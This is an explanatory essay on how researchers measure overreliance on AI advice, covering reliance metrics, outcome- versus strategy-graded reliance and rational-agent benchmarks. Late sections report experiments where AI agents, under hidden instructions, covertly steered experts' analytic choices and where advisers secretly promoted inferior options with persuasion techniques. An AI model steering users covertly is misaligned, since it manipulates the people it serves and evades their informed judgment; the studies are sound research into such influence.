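# Diagnosing Overreliance on AI Predictions from Decision Data

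## AI-assisted decisions and the payoff gap

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans this way, and some courts give judges a computed risk score before they rule on bail. Researchers often compare the realised payoff, which is the average score the person's decisions earned, with the potential payoff, which is the highest average score anyone could have earned by making the best use of the same information. The difference is called the payoff gap. If a doctor with an AI prediction does worse than the available information allowed, the gap alone does not show that the doctor trusted the AI too much.

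A payoff gap does not by itself show overreliance, and sometimes the problem is closer to underreliance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. The second error amounts to counting some of the evidence twice, so underreliance does not fully explain the result either.

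### The parts of a decision problem

The vocabulary for this comparison comes from statistical decision theory. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, lay it out for experiments on people, using a traveller who must decide whether to book a flight. The state is the fact that the decision turns on and that the traveller does not yet know: whether the flight will be late. A signal is any information about the state that the traveller has when deciding, such as the route, the carrier's recent record or an AI's prediction. The prior belief is the probability of a delay before any signal comes in, and the posterior belief is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other:

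$$\Pr(\text{state} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{state and signal})}{\Pr(\text{signal})}$$

In words: of all the occasions on which this signal turns up, take the share in which the flight is in fact late.

A payoff function, or scoring rule, then assigns a score to every pairing of decision and state. In Hullman and colleagues' worked example, booking a flight scores 0.5 if it is punctual and −1 if it is late, while passing it up scores −0.5 if it is punctual and 0.8 if it is late. Booking therefore has the higher expected score as long as the chance of delay is below about 36%. A traveller who books when the chance is 30% has decided well, even if the flight is then late. The potential payoff is usually lower than a perfect score because it is based on the best decisions given the signals, and those sometimes turn out badly.

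Some experiments ask for a probability instead of a decision, and these need a more carefully chosen scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes that a delay has a 70% chance, and the score is 1 minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome (1 for a delay, 0 for no delay). Their expected score is 0.79 if they report 70% and only 0.70 if they report 100%. Without the squaring, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.58, while reporting 100% still gives 0.70. An analyst who used this second rule and then called the participants overconfident would be faulting them for responding to the incentives.

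The potential payoff is the average score of a rational agent, an imaginary decision-maker who knows how signals and states are related, updates by Bayes' rule and always picks the option with the highest expected score. Researchers in this literature use the agent as a benchmark and expect people to fall short of it. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) grants that real decision-makers have limited information and cognitive capacity. She argues that because an analyst usually doesn't know how severe these limits are, it is better to start from a well-understood upper bound and measure departures from it.

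### Judging twice

To determine how a person used the AI, we need to know what they would have decided without it. Most experiments measure this with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, the participant makes an initial prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used some form of this procedure.

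Recording a participant's unaided judgment first shows whether they changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer. If they see the AI's answer from the start and end up agreeing with it, the AI may have persuaded them, or they may have thought so all along. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose framework underlies much of what follows, illustrates the data needed with a hypothetical experiment. Two hundred people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. This yields 4,000 records, each containing the defendant's profile, the unaided judgment, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and whether the defendant was re-arrested.

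One problem with asking for a first answer is that it may change how people treat the second. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) treats this as a reason to use two stages, because participants who see the advice together with the question have less incentive to engage with the task, which can artificially raise measured overreliance. A small experiment provides some support for an effect. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain-teasers. Those without any AI got 33% right on average, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those first invited to answer alone got 67%. The last group also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often. But ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were always correct, so consulting it more could only help.

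Agarwal and colleagues ran several versions of their experiment, including one in which radiologists assessed the cases before seeing the AI's prediction. They found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality. Perhaps radiologists, unlike people doing puzzles online, think hard about a case regardless of when they see the prediction. Whatever the reason, a habit seen in a two-stage experiment may not carry over to a clinic where the AI's prediction is on the screen from the start.

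### Why the direction matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in settings where the AI was better than people. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

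The same three researchers have since built a version that updates itself, in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, since most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, that figure was also negative in 2024, on an almost entirely different set of studies.

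The right remedy for the payoff gap depends on its cause. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) named overreliance and underreliance on AI as possible causes, and these call for opposite remedies. A warning to be sceptical helps a doctor who accepts every prediction but harms one who already discounts good advice. Overreliance gets more public attention. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,339 entries in a database of AI incidents. They found that the yearly number involving overreliance had grown as AI spread, while its share of all incidents had not fallen over the decade. I expect such a database to underrepresent underreliance, though, because a doctor who acts on a wrong prediction may cause an incident that someone reports, whereas ignoring a right one usually results in an ordinary misdiagnosis.

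### Two hundred cases

Both meta-analyses compare AI-assisted people with either the person or the AI working alone, whichever does better. This benchmark is lower than the potential payoff, because someone who knows *when* each is better can beat both. An invented example with small numbers shows the difference.

A doctor decides whether each of 200 patients has a disease and earns one point for each correct answer. The doctor first judges each case alone, then sees the AI's prediction and makes a final decision. The doctor's initial judgment matches the AI's prediction in 100 cases and differs in the other 100. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Each disagreement is either routine or unusual, and the doctor can see which.

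| Cases | Number | AI right | Unaided judgment right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Disagreement, routine | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Disagreement, unusual | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 130 |

When the AI and the unaided judgment agree, following either gives the same answer, and that answer is right nine times in ten, so going against it would usually be a mistake. The strategies therefore differ only in the 100 cases where the two disagree. In those cases, always following the AI earns 48 + 12 = 60 points, and always sticking with the unaided judgment earns 12 + 28 = 40. Following the AI in routine cases and one's own judgment in unusual ones earns 48 + 28 = 76.

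The prior belief that the AI is right in a disagreement is 60%. Seeing that the case is routine raises it to 80%, and seeing that it is unusual lowers it to 30%. A rational agent therefore follows the AI in routine cases and their own judgment in unusual ones. Including the 90 points from the agreements, this gives a potential payoff of 166 points out of 200, or 0.83 per case. The baseline payoff, which comes from the better of the two fixed policies (always following the AI or always following oneself), is 150 points, or 0.75 per case. A doctor who always followed the AI would match the baseline and still have a payoff gap of 16 points, or 0.08 per case.

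### What the diagnosis takes for granted

Suppose the doctor's final answers earn 64 points on the disagreements, 12 short of the possible 76. We can conclude from this gap that the doctor relied on the AI too much only if four things are true.

1. The payoff is known. One point per correct answer is the analyst's rule, and the doctor may be working to another, in which a missed disease is far worse than a false alarm. Effort counts too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case unaided at some cost in effort, and shows that accepting too often by the analyst's lights can be perfectly rational. In the example, the doctor's own answer beats the AI's by 0.4 points per unusual case (70% right against 30%). If working out such a case costs effort worth half a point, a doctor who has not yet done so should defer. Even what counts as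 correct can be uncertain: most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored their radiologists against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

2. The potential payoff can be calculated. In the example someone has simply handed us the fact that the AI is right in 80% of routine disagreements. With real scans no two cases are alike, and the analyst has to estimate such figures from limited data.

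3. The shortfall is the person's error. The doctor can see that a case is unusual, but that helps only if the doctor also had some way of knowing that the AI does badly on unusual cases. Without it, the 76 points were available to the analyst and not to the doctor.

4. The direction of the error can be read from the data. The size of the gap won't reveal it. Take one doctor who follows the AI in all 60 routine disagreements and in 30 of the 40 unusual ones, and another who follows it in 40 of the routine disagreements and in none of the unusual ones. If the cases each picks are typical of their type, both earn 64 points. The first followed the AI in 90 disagreements and the second in 40, where the best policy follows it in 60.

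## What reliance means and what choices show of it

The two doctors each earned 64 points on the disagreements. We will call the one who followed the AI in 90 cases the trusting doctor and the one who followed it in 40 the sceptical doctor. To distinguish them, an analyst needs to measure how much each relied on the AI, but the measures researchers have proposed capture different things.

"Reliance" can mean at least four things. A person *agrees* with the AI if their final answer matches the AI's. They *switch* to the AI's answer if their unaided answer was different. The AI *influences* them if they would have decided differently, or judged the odds differently, without it. They *rely on it too much* if they give it more influence than would maximise their expected payoff.

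One of these can easily occur without another. A doctor can agree with the AI without having looked at its prediction. A doctor who changes an answer may simply have had second thoughts. If a prediction of disease raises a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to 40%, it has influenced them a good deal, even though they still decide that the patient is probably healthy. In the running example, a doctor who switches to the AI's answer in every routine disagreement is relying on it heavily, but exactly as much as they should.

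### Counting agreements and switches

Write $h$ for the unaided judgment, $m$ for the AI's answer and $a$ for the final answer. Three measures need nothing else:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \Pr(a = m)$$

$$\text{switch rate} = \Pr(a \neq h)$$

$$\text{reliance rate} = \Pr(a = m \mid m \neq h)$$

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 used the agreement rate and 8 used the switch rate. Guo and colleagues propose the reliance rate as the definition of reliance. They restrict it to cases where the person's unaided judgment differs from the AI's answer because, when the two match, it is impossible to tell which one the person followed.

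That restriction matters a lot in practice because the agreement rate rises with doctors' competence as well as with how much they defer to the AI. In the running example, a doctor who uses the best policy agrees with the AI in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. But the doctor already agreed with it in 100 of those cases before seeing the prediction, so the AI changed the answer in only 60. With better training, the same doctor might have matched the AI unaided in 150 cases, and could then have ignored it and still agreed with it 75% of the time.

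When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with the AI and then changes their answer adopts the AI's. With more possible answers, they can also switch to a third, which raises the switch rate but not the reliance rate.

For answers on a scale, such as probabilities, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{unaided judgment}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{unaided judgment}}$$

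A doctor who starts at 30%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 45% has moved 15 points out of a possible 50, which gives a weight of advice of 0.3. If this doctor diagnoses disease only above 50%, the diagnosis stays the same and the switch rate misses the change. The weight of advice is also a problem when the unaided judgment and the AI's answer are close. Someone who moves from 79% to 82% after seeing an 80% gets a weight of 3, and if the two answers are equal, the formula divides by zero.

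### Identical choices, different influence

Suppose a specialist sees the same 200 patients with the AI's predictions on the screen from the start. The specialist ignores the predictions but happens to give the same 200 final answers as an ordinary doctor who follows the best policy. These answers match the AI's in 160 cases and are right in 166.

The two doctors can't be told apart by their final choices, but the AI changed 60 of the ordinary doctor's answers and none of the specialist's. Without the AI, the specialist would still get 166 right, while the ordinary doctor would drop to 130.

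The example is contrived, since no specialist would match the policy in every case, but a person can often agree with an AI without relying on it. If a person and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree in 82% of cases, even if the person never looks at the AI's answers. They agree more often still if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

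### Measures that use the right answer

None of the measures so far depends on whether the AI was right. The most common way of bringing that in is to define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice:

$$\text{overreliance by outcome} = \Pr(a = m \mid m \text{ wrong})$$

$$\text{underreliance by outcome} = \Pr(a \neq m \mid m \text{ right})$$

Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view. It has a difficulty with cases of agreement. In the running example, the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer in 10 of their 100 agreements. If the doctor keeps that answer, the traditional view counts it as overreliance, although the AI changed nothing. When these cases are included, a doctor following the best policy accepts 22 of the AI's 50 wrong answers (44%), compared with 12 of 40 (30%) among the disagreements alone.

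In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that avoid this by using only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right to begin with. Writing $N$ for a number of cases:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{N(h \text{ wrong},\ m \text{ right},\ a \text{ right})}{N(h \text{ wrong},\ m \text{ right})}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{N(h \text{ right},\ m \text{ wrong},\ a \text{ right})}{N(h \text{ right},\ m \text{ wrong})}$$

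Relative AI reliance is how often people change a wrong answer to the correct one when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Ten of the 22 reviewed studies report relative AI reliance and nine report relative self-reliance.

Researchers have not settled on labels for reliance, so two studies could observe the same behaviour and report results that sound opposite. Suppose a doctor starts with a wrong answer, sees a correct prediction and adopts it. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza and colleagues' scheme.

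The running example has only two possible answers, so we can calculate all of these measures for a doctor who follows the best policy and for the other two doctors. As before, each doctor picks cases that are typical of their type.

| | Best policy | Trusting doctor | Sceptical doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Switch rate | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Reliance rate | 60% | 90% | 40% |
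| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 95% | 53% |
| Relative self-reliance | 70% | 18% | 80% |
| Points on the 100 disagreements | 76 | 64 | 64 |

The table makes the difference between the two doctors immediately clear, but only because it has a column for the best policy. Without that column, a reader might think the ideal is 100% on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which nobody in the example can reach.

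### The mistakes that the best policy makes

The best policy follows the AI in all 60 routine disagreements, where the AI is wrong 12 times, and sides with the doctor in all 40 unusual ones, where the AI is right 12 times. So a doctor who makes the best possible use of the available information still accepts 12 of the AI's 40 wrong answers (30%) and rejects 12 of its 60 right ones (20%). Grading each decision by its outcome would count this doctor as both overrelying and underrelying on the AI.

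Trying to fix either fault would lower the doctor's score. The doctor could accept fewer wrong answers only by refusing the AI's answers in some routine cases, where it is right four times out of five. Refusing ten of these answers would avoid two wrong ones but lose eight right ones, so measured overreliance would fall while the doctor's score dropped by six points.

At the extreme, this produces a doctor who never follows the AI when the two disagree. This doctor has zero overreliance in those cases but earns 40 points, fewer than either of the two flawed doctors. A training course that produced such doctors would look like a complete success in a study that reported only how often doctors accepted wrong advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies report a measure of overreliance and 8 report a measure of underreliance. At least five therefore report the first without the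 second, though some of these may have detected underreliance with another measure.

Guo and colleagues point to a contradiction in how researchers have interpreted their own results. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it is natural to infer that they should have followed its advice more. Yet when researchers count the mistakes in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

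The running example can produce the same puzzle. Suppose a doctor follows the AI in 60 disagreements picked at random. On average they earn 36 points where they follow it and 16 where they don't. The total of 52 is less than the 60 they would earn by always following the AI, which suggests they trust it too little. But including the 10 shared errors, they make 58 mistakes, and 34 of these come from accepting a wrong answer, which suggests they trust it too much. Their reliance rate is 60%, the same as under the best policy, but they follow the AI in the wrong cases.

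Guo and colleagues also object that outcome grading treats all mistakes alike. Suppose two doctors each accept a wrong AI prediction. In the first doctor's case, the AI had a 51% chance of being right and the doctor alone had a 49% chance. In the second doctor's case, the chances were 10% and 90%. Outcome grading counts both as overreliance equally, but only the second doctor gave up a good chance of a correct answer.

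### Grading the strategy

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) introduced the terms outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance for this distinction. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if they follow the AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, they rely appropriately if they follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would alone. Someone who follows the AI in a routine case where it happens to err has therefore relied inappropriately by outcome but appropriately by strategy, like the traveller who sensibly booked a flight that turned out to be late.

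The trusting doctor follows the AI in 30 unusual cases where the doctor's own judgment was more likely to be right. Under strategy grading, that is 30 instances of overreliance and none of underreliance. The sceptical doctor rejects the AI's answer in 20 routine cases, which is 20 instances of underreliance and none of overreliance. Outcome grading finds both errors in both doctors. The trusting doctor accepts 33 wrong answers and rejects 3 right ones. The sceptical doctor rejects 28 right answers and accepts 8 wrong ones, which count as overreliance even though this doctor never trusted the AI when they shouldn't have.

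Strategy grading also explains why the two doctors score equally. The trusting doctor makes 30 mistakes and loses an average of 0.4 points on each, by choosing an answer with a 30% chance of being right over one with a 70% chance. The sceptical doctor makes 20 mistakes and loses an average of 0.6 points on each (20% instead of 80%), so each doctor loses 12 points in total.

Outcome grading has remained popular because it requires only an answer key. Strategy grading requires the chances that the AI and the person are each right, given everything the person could see. A person's reliance rate alone is not enough to judge their strategy either. Guo and colleagues define overreliance as a reliance rate above that of a rational decision-maker. This definition accounts for chance, but it still passes the doctor who follows the AI in 60 random cases, because it considers only how often the doctor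 follows the AI and not in which cases.

Grading people by whether they accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones works well in one situation, when they can easily check those answers. Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation of the AI's answer helps people only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If someone can check a quotation against its source in a few seconds, they can see whether the AI is right, and their best strategy is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Grading by outcomes then agrees with grading by the best strategy given what the person could see. The two methods differ when checking is impossible, as with a forecast of re-arrest, or so laborious that it may not be worth the effort.

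### Wrong suggestions adopted 61% of the time

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of grading. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people recruited online. On the questions where the model was least confident, a separate group of 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering.

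On the 122 low-confidence questions used for testing, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the model got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance because the suggestions helped only when the model was right.

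That is a fair description of the outcome, but it is much less clear that it describes the participants' strategy. The model was right on 37.7% of these questions and unassisted people on 28.4%. A participant who couldn't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones would have done best to take its top answer every time, and would then have adopted 100% of the wrong ones. The actual participants were more selective and got 38.3% right, almost the same as if they had always taken the top answer. They could have done better with some way of recognising the model's errors, but the adoption figures don't establish that they had one.

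A 61.0% adoption rate does not mean that the AI changed 61.0% of the answers. The people who saw the suggestions never gave an unaided judgment, and some would have made the same mistake alone, since unassisted people got four in five of these questions wrong. Even the unassisted group was allowed to consult the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. The adoption count also seems to include both suggestions. On questions the model got right, 77.0% adopted a suggestion but only 60.9% answered correctly, so many people must have adopted the wrong one.

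Xu and colleagues also made a comparison that comes closer to measuring the suggestions' influence. They found 15 questions where neither suggestion was correct and most unassisted people were right but most assisted people were wrong. They also found 20 questions where one of the suggestions was correct but most assisted people didn't take it. By this count, underreliance was slightly more common than overreliance. The numbers are small and come from different groups of people, but they suggest the opposite of the headline result.

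### Recovering the unaided judgment

The most direct way to measure influence is to ask for the unaided judgment first, as most experiments do. But this may change how people treat the advice, and people sometimes give different answers when asked the same hard question twice, even without advice. If the doctor would reverse 10% of their judgments on a second look, then about 10 of the 100 disagreements would end in a "switch" to the AI's answer even if the doctor never saw it. An experiment can correct for these reversals by giving some participants a second look without a prediction.

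Fogliato and colleagues tested the worry about answering first on predictions of re-arrest. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the defendant's profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing the recommendation. Guo and colleagues report that the experiment found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false positives and false negatives. People with equal accuracy could still have different habits, as the example of the trusting and sceptical doctors shows.

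If nobody recorded an unaided judgment, researchers can sometimes model it. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to infer reliance without asking for a separate first answer. Participants classified noisy images, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and sometimes without. The researchers used the unassisted answers to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty, then predicted what the person would probably have answered alone. They inferred how readily people took the AI's suggestion from how far the assisted answers departed from that prediction. In a further experiment, they also asked for the unaided judgment, and the model's estimates tracked what people actually did.

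The reasoning comes down to simple arithmetic if one assumes that advice only ever moves people towards the AI:

$$\text{reliance rate} = \frac{\text{agreement with AI present} - \text{agreement expected without it}}{1 - \text{agreement expected without it}}$$

For the ordinary doctor on the best policy, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is correct. For the specialist who ignores the screen, it gives (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0. The two doctors' final choices are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of how each would have decided alone. If the analyst wrongly puts the ordinary doctor's expected agreement at 60%, the reliance rate is 0.5. Later models allow reliance to vary over time. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), for instance, treat trust as a hidden state that shifts as the person works with the AI. These models also need an estimate of the unaided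 judgment, and a hospital that has used the AI for every scan since it opened may have no unassisted decisions to learn from.

On-screen behavior is another source of evidence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and graded overreliance by the extent to which those errors appeared in the final work. People who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading of the task, paste whole passages and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. Those who let fewer through read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

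Liu and colleagues used logs because outcomes alone cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Someone who checks an answer and finds it sound submits the same text as someone who pastes it unread, but a log can show who checked. However, the patterns in this study are the ones associated with accepting planted errors, so they still depend on a definition based on outcomes. The researchers also set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish. Under that pressure, pasting a long passage might be sensible.

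### Randomising the advice

An experimenter who controls the advice can do without the unaided judgment altogether. For each person, a coin flip decides whether the AI favours option A or option B. Since the coin has nothing to do with what people already think, any systematic difference between the two groups must come from the advice:

$$\text{effect} = \Pr(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours A}) - \Pr(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours B})$$

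If the advice has no effect, people's choices match it half the time by chance. In general, the share of choices that match is one half plus half the effect.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design in October 2026 with 50 professional analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports their test of the usual assumption behind such work, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand tasks to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

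The work involved four analytical decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes over time
- assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
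- weight the results by production or count every farm equally

The recommendation was a fifth decision. For each of the five, a coin flip set which option the analyst's agent would lean towards, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the instructions also barred it from falsifying data and required it to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

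On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By the formula, this corresponds to an effect of 72 percentage points (50 + 72/2 = 86). If no analyst chose an option because the agent leaned against it, the agent's lean, which was set by a coin flip, determined about 72% of these decisions. In the remaining 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those choices matched its lean by chance.

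The trial also accounted for changes of mind unrelated to the agent, which an ordinary switch rate includes. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent leaned the other way than if it leaned their way. Unrelated changes of mind should be about equally common in both groups, so the comparison removes them.

The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent may not have needed to argue for a recommendation directly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the randomly assigned leans on the analytical decisions, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

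Asking the analysts would have revealed little of this. They mostly remembered their choices correctly, but over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how much people followed the agent, though a trial with 50 participants could have missed a moderate difference.

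### Deference without a right answer

These results are strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that it influenced them too much. Both options in each analytical decision were defensible, so an analyst who sided with the agent lost nothing that the researchers could score. Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the person's judgment and the AI's are equally uninformative, so every reliance rate from 0% to 100% leads to about the same performance. The four analytical decisions were built to resemble this case. Herdagdelen and colleagues themselves note that the standard definition of overreliance presupposes a correct answer.

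The analysts also had reason to respect the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. It is reasonable to give an assistant the benefit of the doubt on a close call when it is that useful in the parts of a job one can check. We cannot tell from the trial whether the analysts did that or found its arguments convincing. They heard the best honest case for only one side, which a sensible person may well accept.

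One part of the trial came close to testing for overreliance. The cooperative's board had set a productivity gain of roughly 3–4% as the threshold for extending the service, so an analyst's own estimate favoured one recommendation over the other. Going against that estimate to follow the agent would be hard to defend. The agent's lean raised the share of these mismatched recommendations by 23 percentage points, but with so few participants this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

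Reliance on a shared model could also cause harm that doesn't show up in any individual's payoff. If many teams use the same model and it is biased in the same direction for all of them, their analyses will agree for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Independent studies would then seem to confirm one another. The researchers propose that agents present the strongest case for both sides, or elicit the user's unaided judgment by asking for it before giving their own view.

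An experiment with a known best option can show that influence did harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a friend. One adviser was neutral. The other two were secretly designed to promote an inferior option, and one of them also used established persuasion techniques. These two advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight, and most people still called them helpful.

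In this experiment, the advice changed participants' choices and left them worse off, which the trial with the analysts could not have shown. The participants may still have been following a good strategy. If nearly all the advisers a person meets are honest and competent, it makes sense to follow their advice, even though a rigged adviser will occasionally exploit this. Whether the participants trusted too readily depends on how common rigged advisers are outside the laboratory, and on whether the participants could have spotted the inferior option from the facts in front of them.

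## How the potential payoff is calculated

To grade a strategy, an analyst needs to know how many points the best strategy would have scored. In the running example, we could read this score, 166 out of 200, from the table. In a real experiment, the analyst has to estimate it from the records, and the most obvious method can give a score higher than anyone could have achieved.

### The baseline, the potential and the unit

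Write $\theta$ for the state, $v$ for the signals in a case and $S(a, \theta)$ for the payoff from giving answer $a$. As before, $h$ is the unaided judgment and $m$ is the AI's answer. In their framework for measuring reliance, Guo and colleagues define the baseline payoff $R_0$ and the potential payoff $R$ as

$$R_0 = \max\{\mathbb{E}[S(h,\theta)],\ \mathbb{E}[S(m,\theta)]\}$$

$$R = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max\{\mathbb{E}[S(h,\theta) \mid v],\ \mathbb{E}[S(m,\theta) \mid v]\}\big]$$

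where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over cases. The formulas differ only in the order of two steps. For the baseline, the analyst averages each policy's payoff over all cases and then keeps the better policy. For the potential, the analyst picks the better answer separately for each signal and averages afterwards. In the running example, the formulas give the figures found earlier: a baseline of 0.75 per case and a potential of 0.83.

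The difference between the potential and the baseline, $\Delta = R - R_0$, is 0.08. This is the most anyone could gain by knowing when to follow the AI instead of sticking to one policy throughout. Guo and colleagues measure payoffs in units of $\Delta$, so a realised payoff $B$ becomes $(B - R_0)/\Delta$, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the potential. The trusting and sceptical doctors each earn 154 points out of 200, or 0.77 per case, so both score 0.25. The doctor who follows the AI in 60 disagreements picked at random earns 142 points, or 0.71 per case, and scores −0.5.

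The size of the unit shows how much people could gain by knowing when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged, with an AI's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine. The participants did worse than the baseline, but even the potential was only slightly above it, because the AI was so consistently better than the participants. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would have gained little over following it every time, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

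This scale comes from *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Its baseline is the payoff from taking the same action every time without looking at the chart. Some later work on AI advice uses "baseline" in the same sense, so a gain over "the baseline" can mean a gain over having no information.

### From records to an estimate

When there are only a few possible signals, the estimate takes five steps.

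1. Pair the signals in each record with the outcome. One record might read: routine case, doctor says healthy, AI says disease, patient had the disease.
2. Estimate the posterior for each signal by counting. For the AI in routine disagreements, this gives 48 out of 60, or 80%.
3. For each signal, choose the answer with the highest expected payoff.
4. Score that answer against the actual outcome in every record and take the average.
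5. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to see how much the result depends on chance.

The last step is bootstrapping. The analyst draws 200 records at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst repeats this a thousand times and calculates an estimate from each sample. The spread of these estimates indicates the uncertainty.

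In the running example, the unit is 16 points, but 95% of resamples would put it between roughly 4 and 28. The trusting doctor beat the baseline by 4 points. If we hold those 4 points fixed, they are a quarter of the available gain when the unit is 16, all of it when the unit is 4, and a seventh when it is 28. With 200 cases, we can tell that the doctor fell short of 166, but the score of 0.25 could easily be far off.

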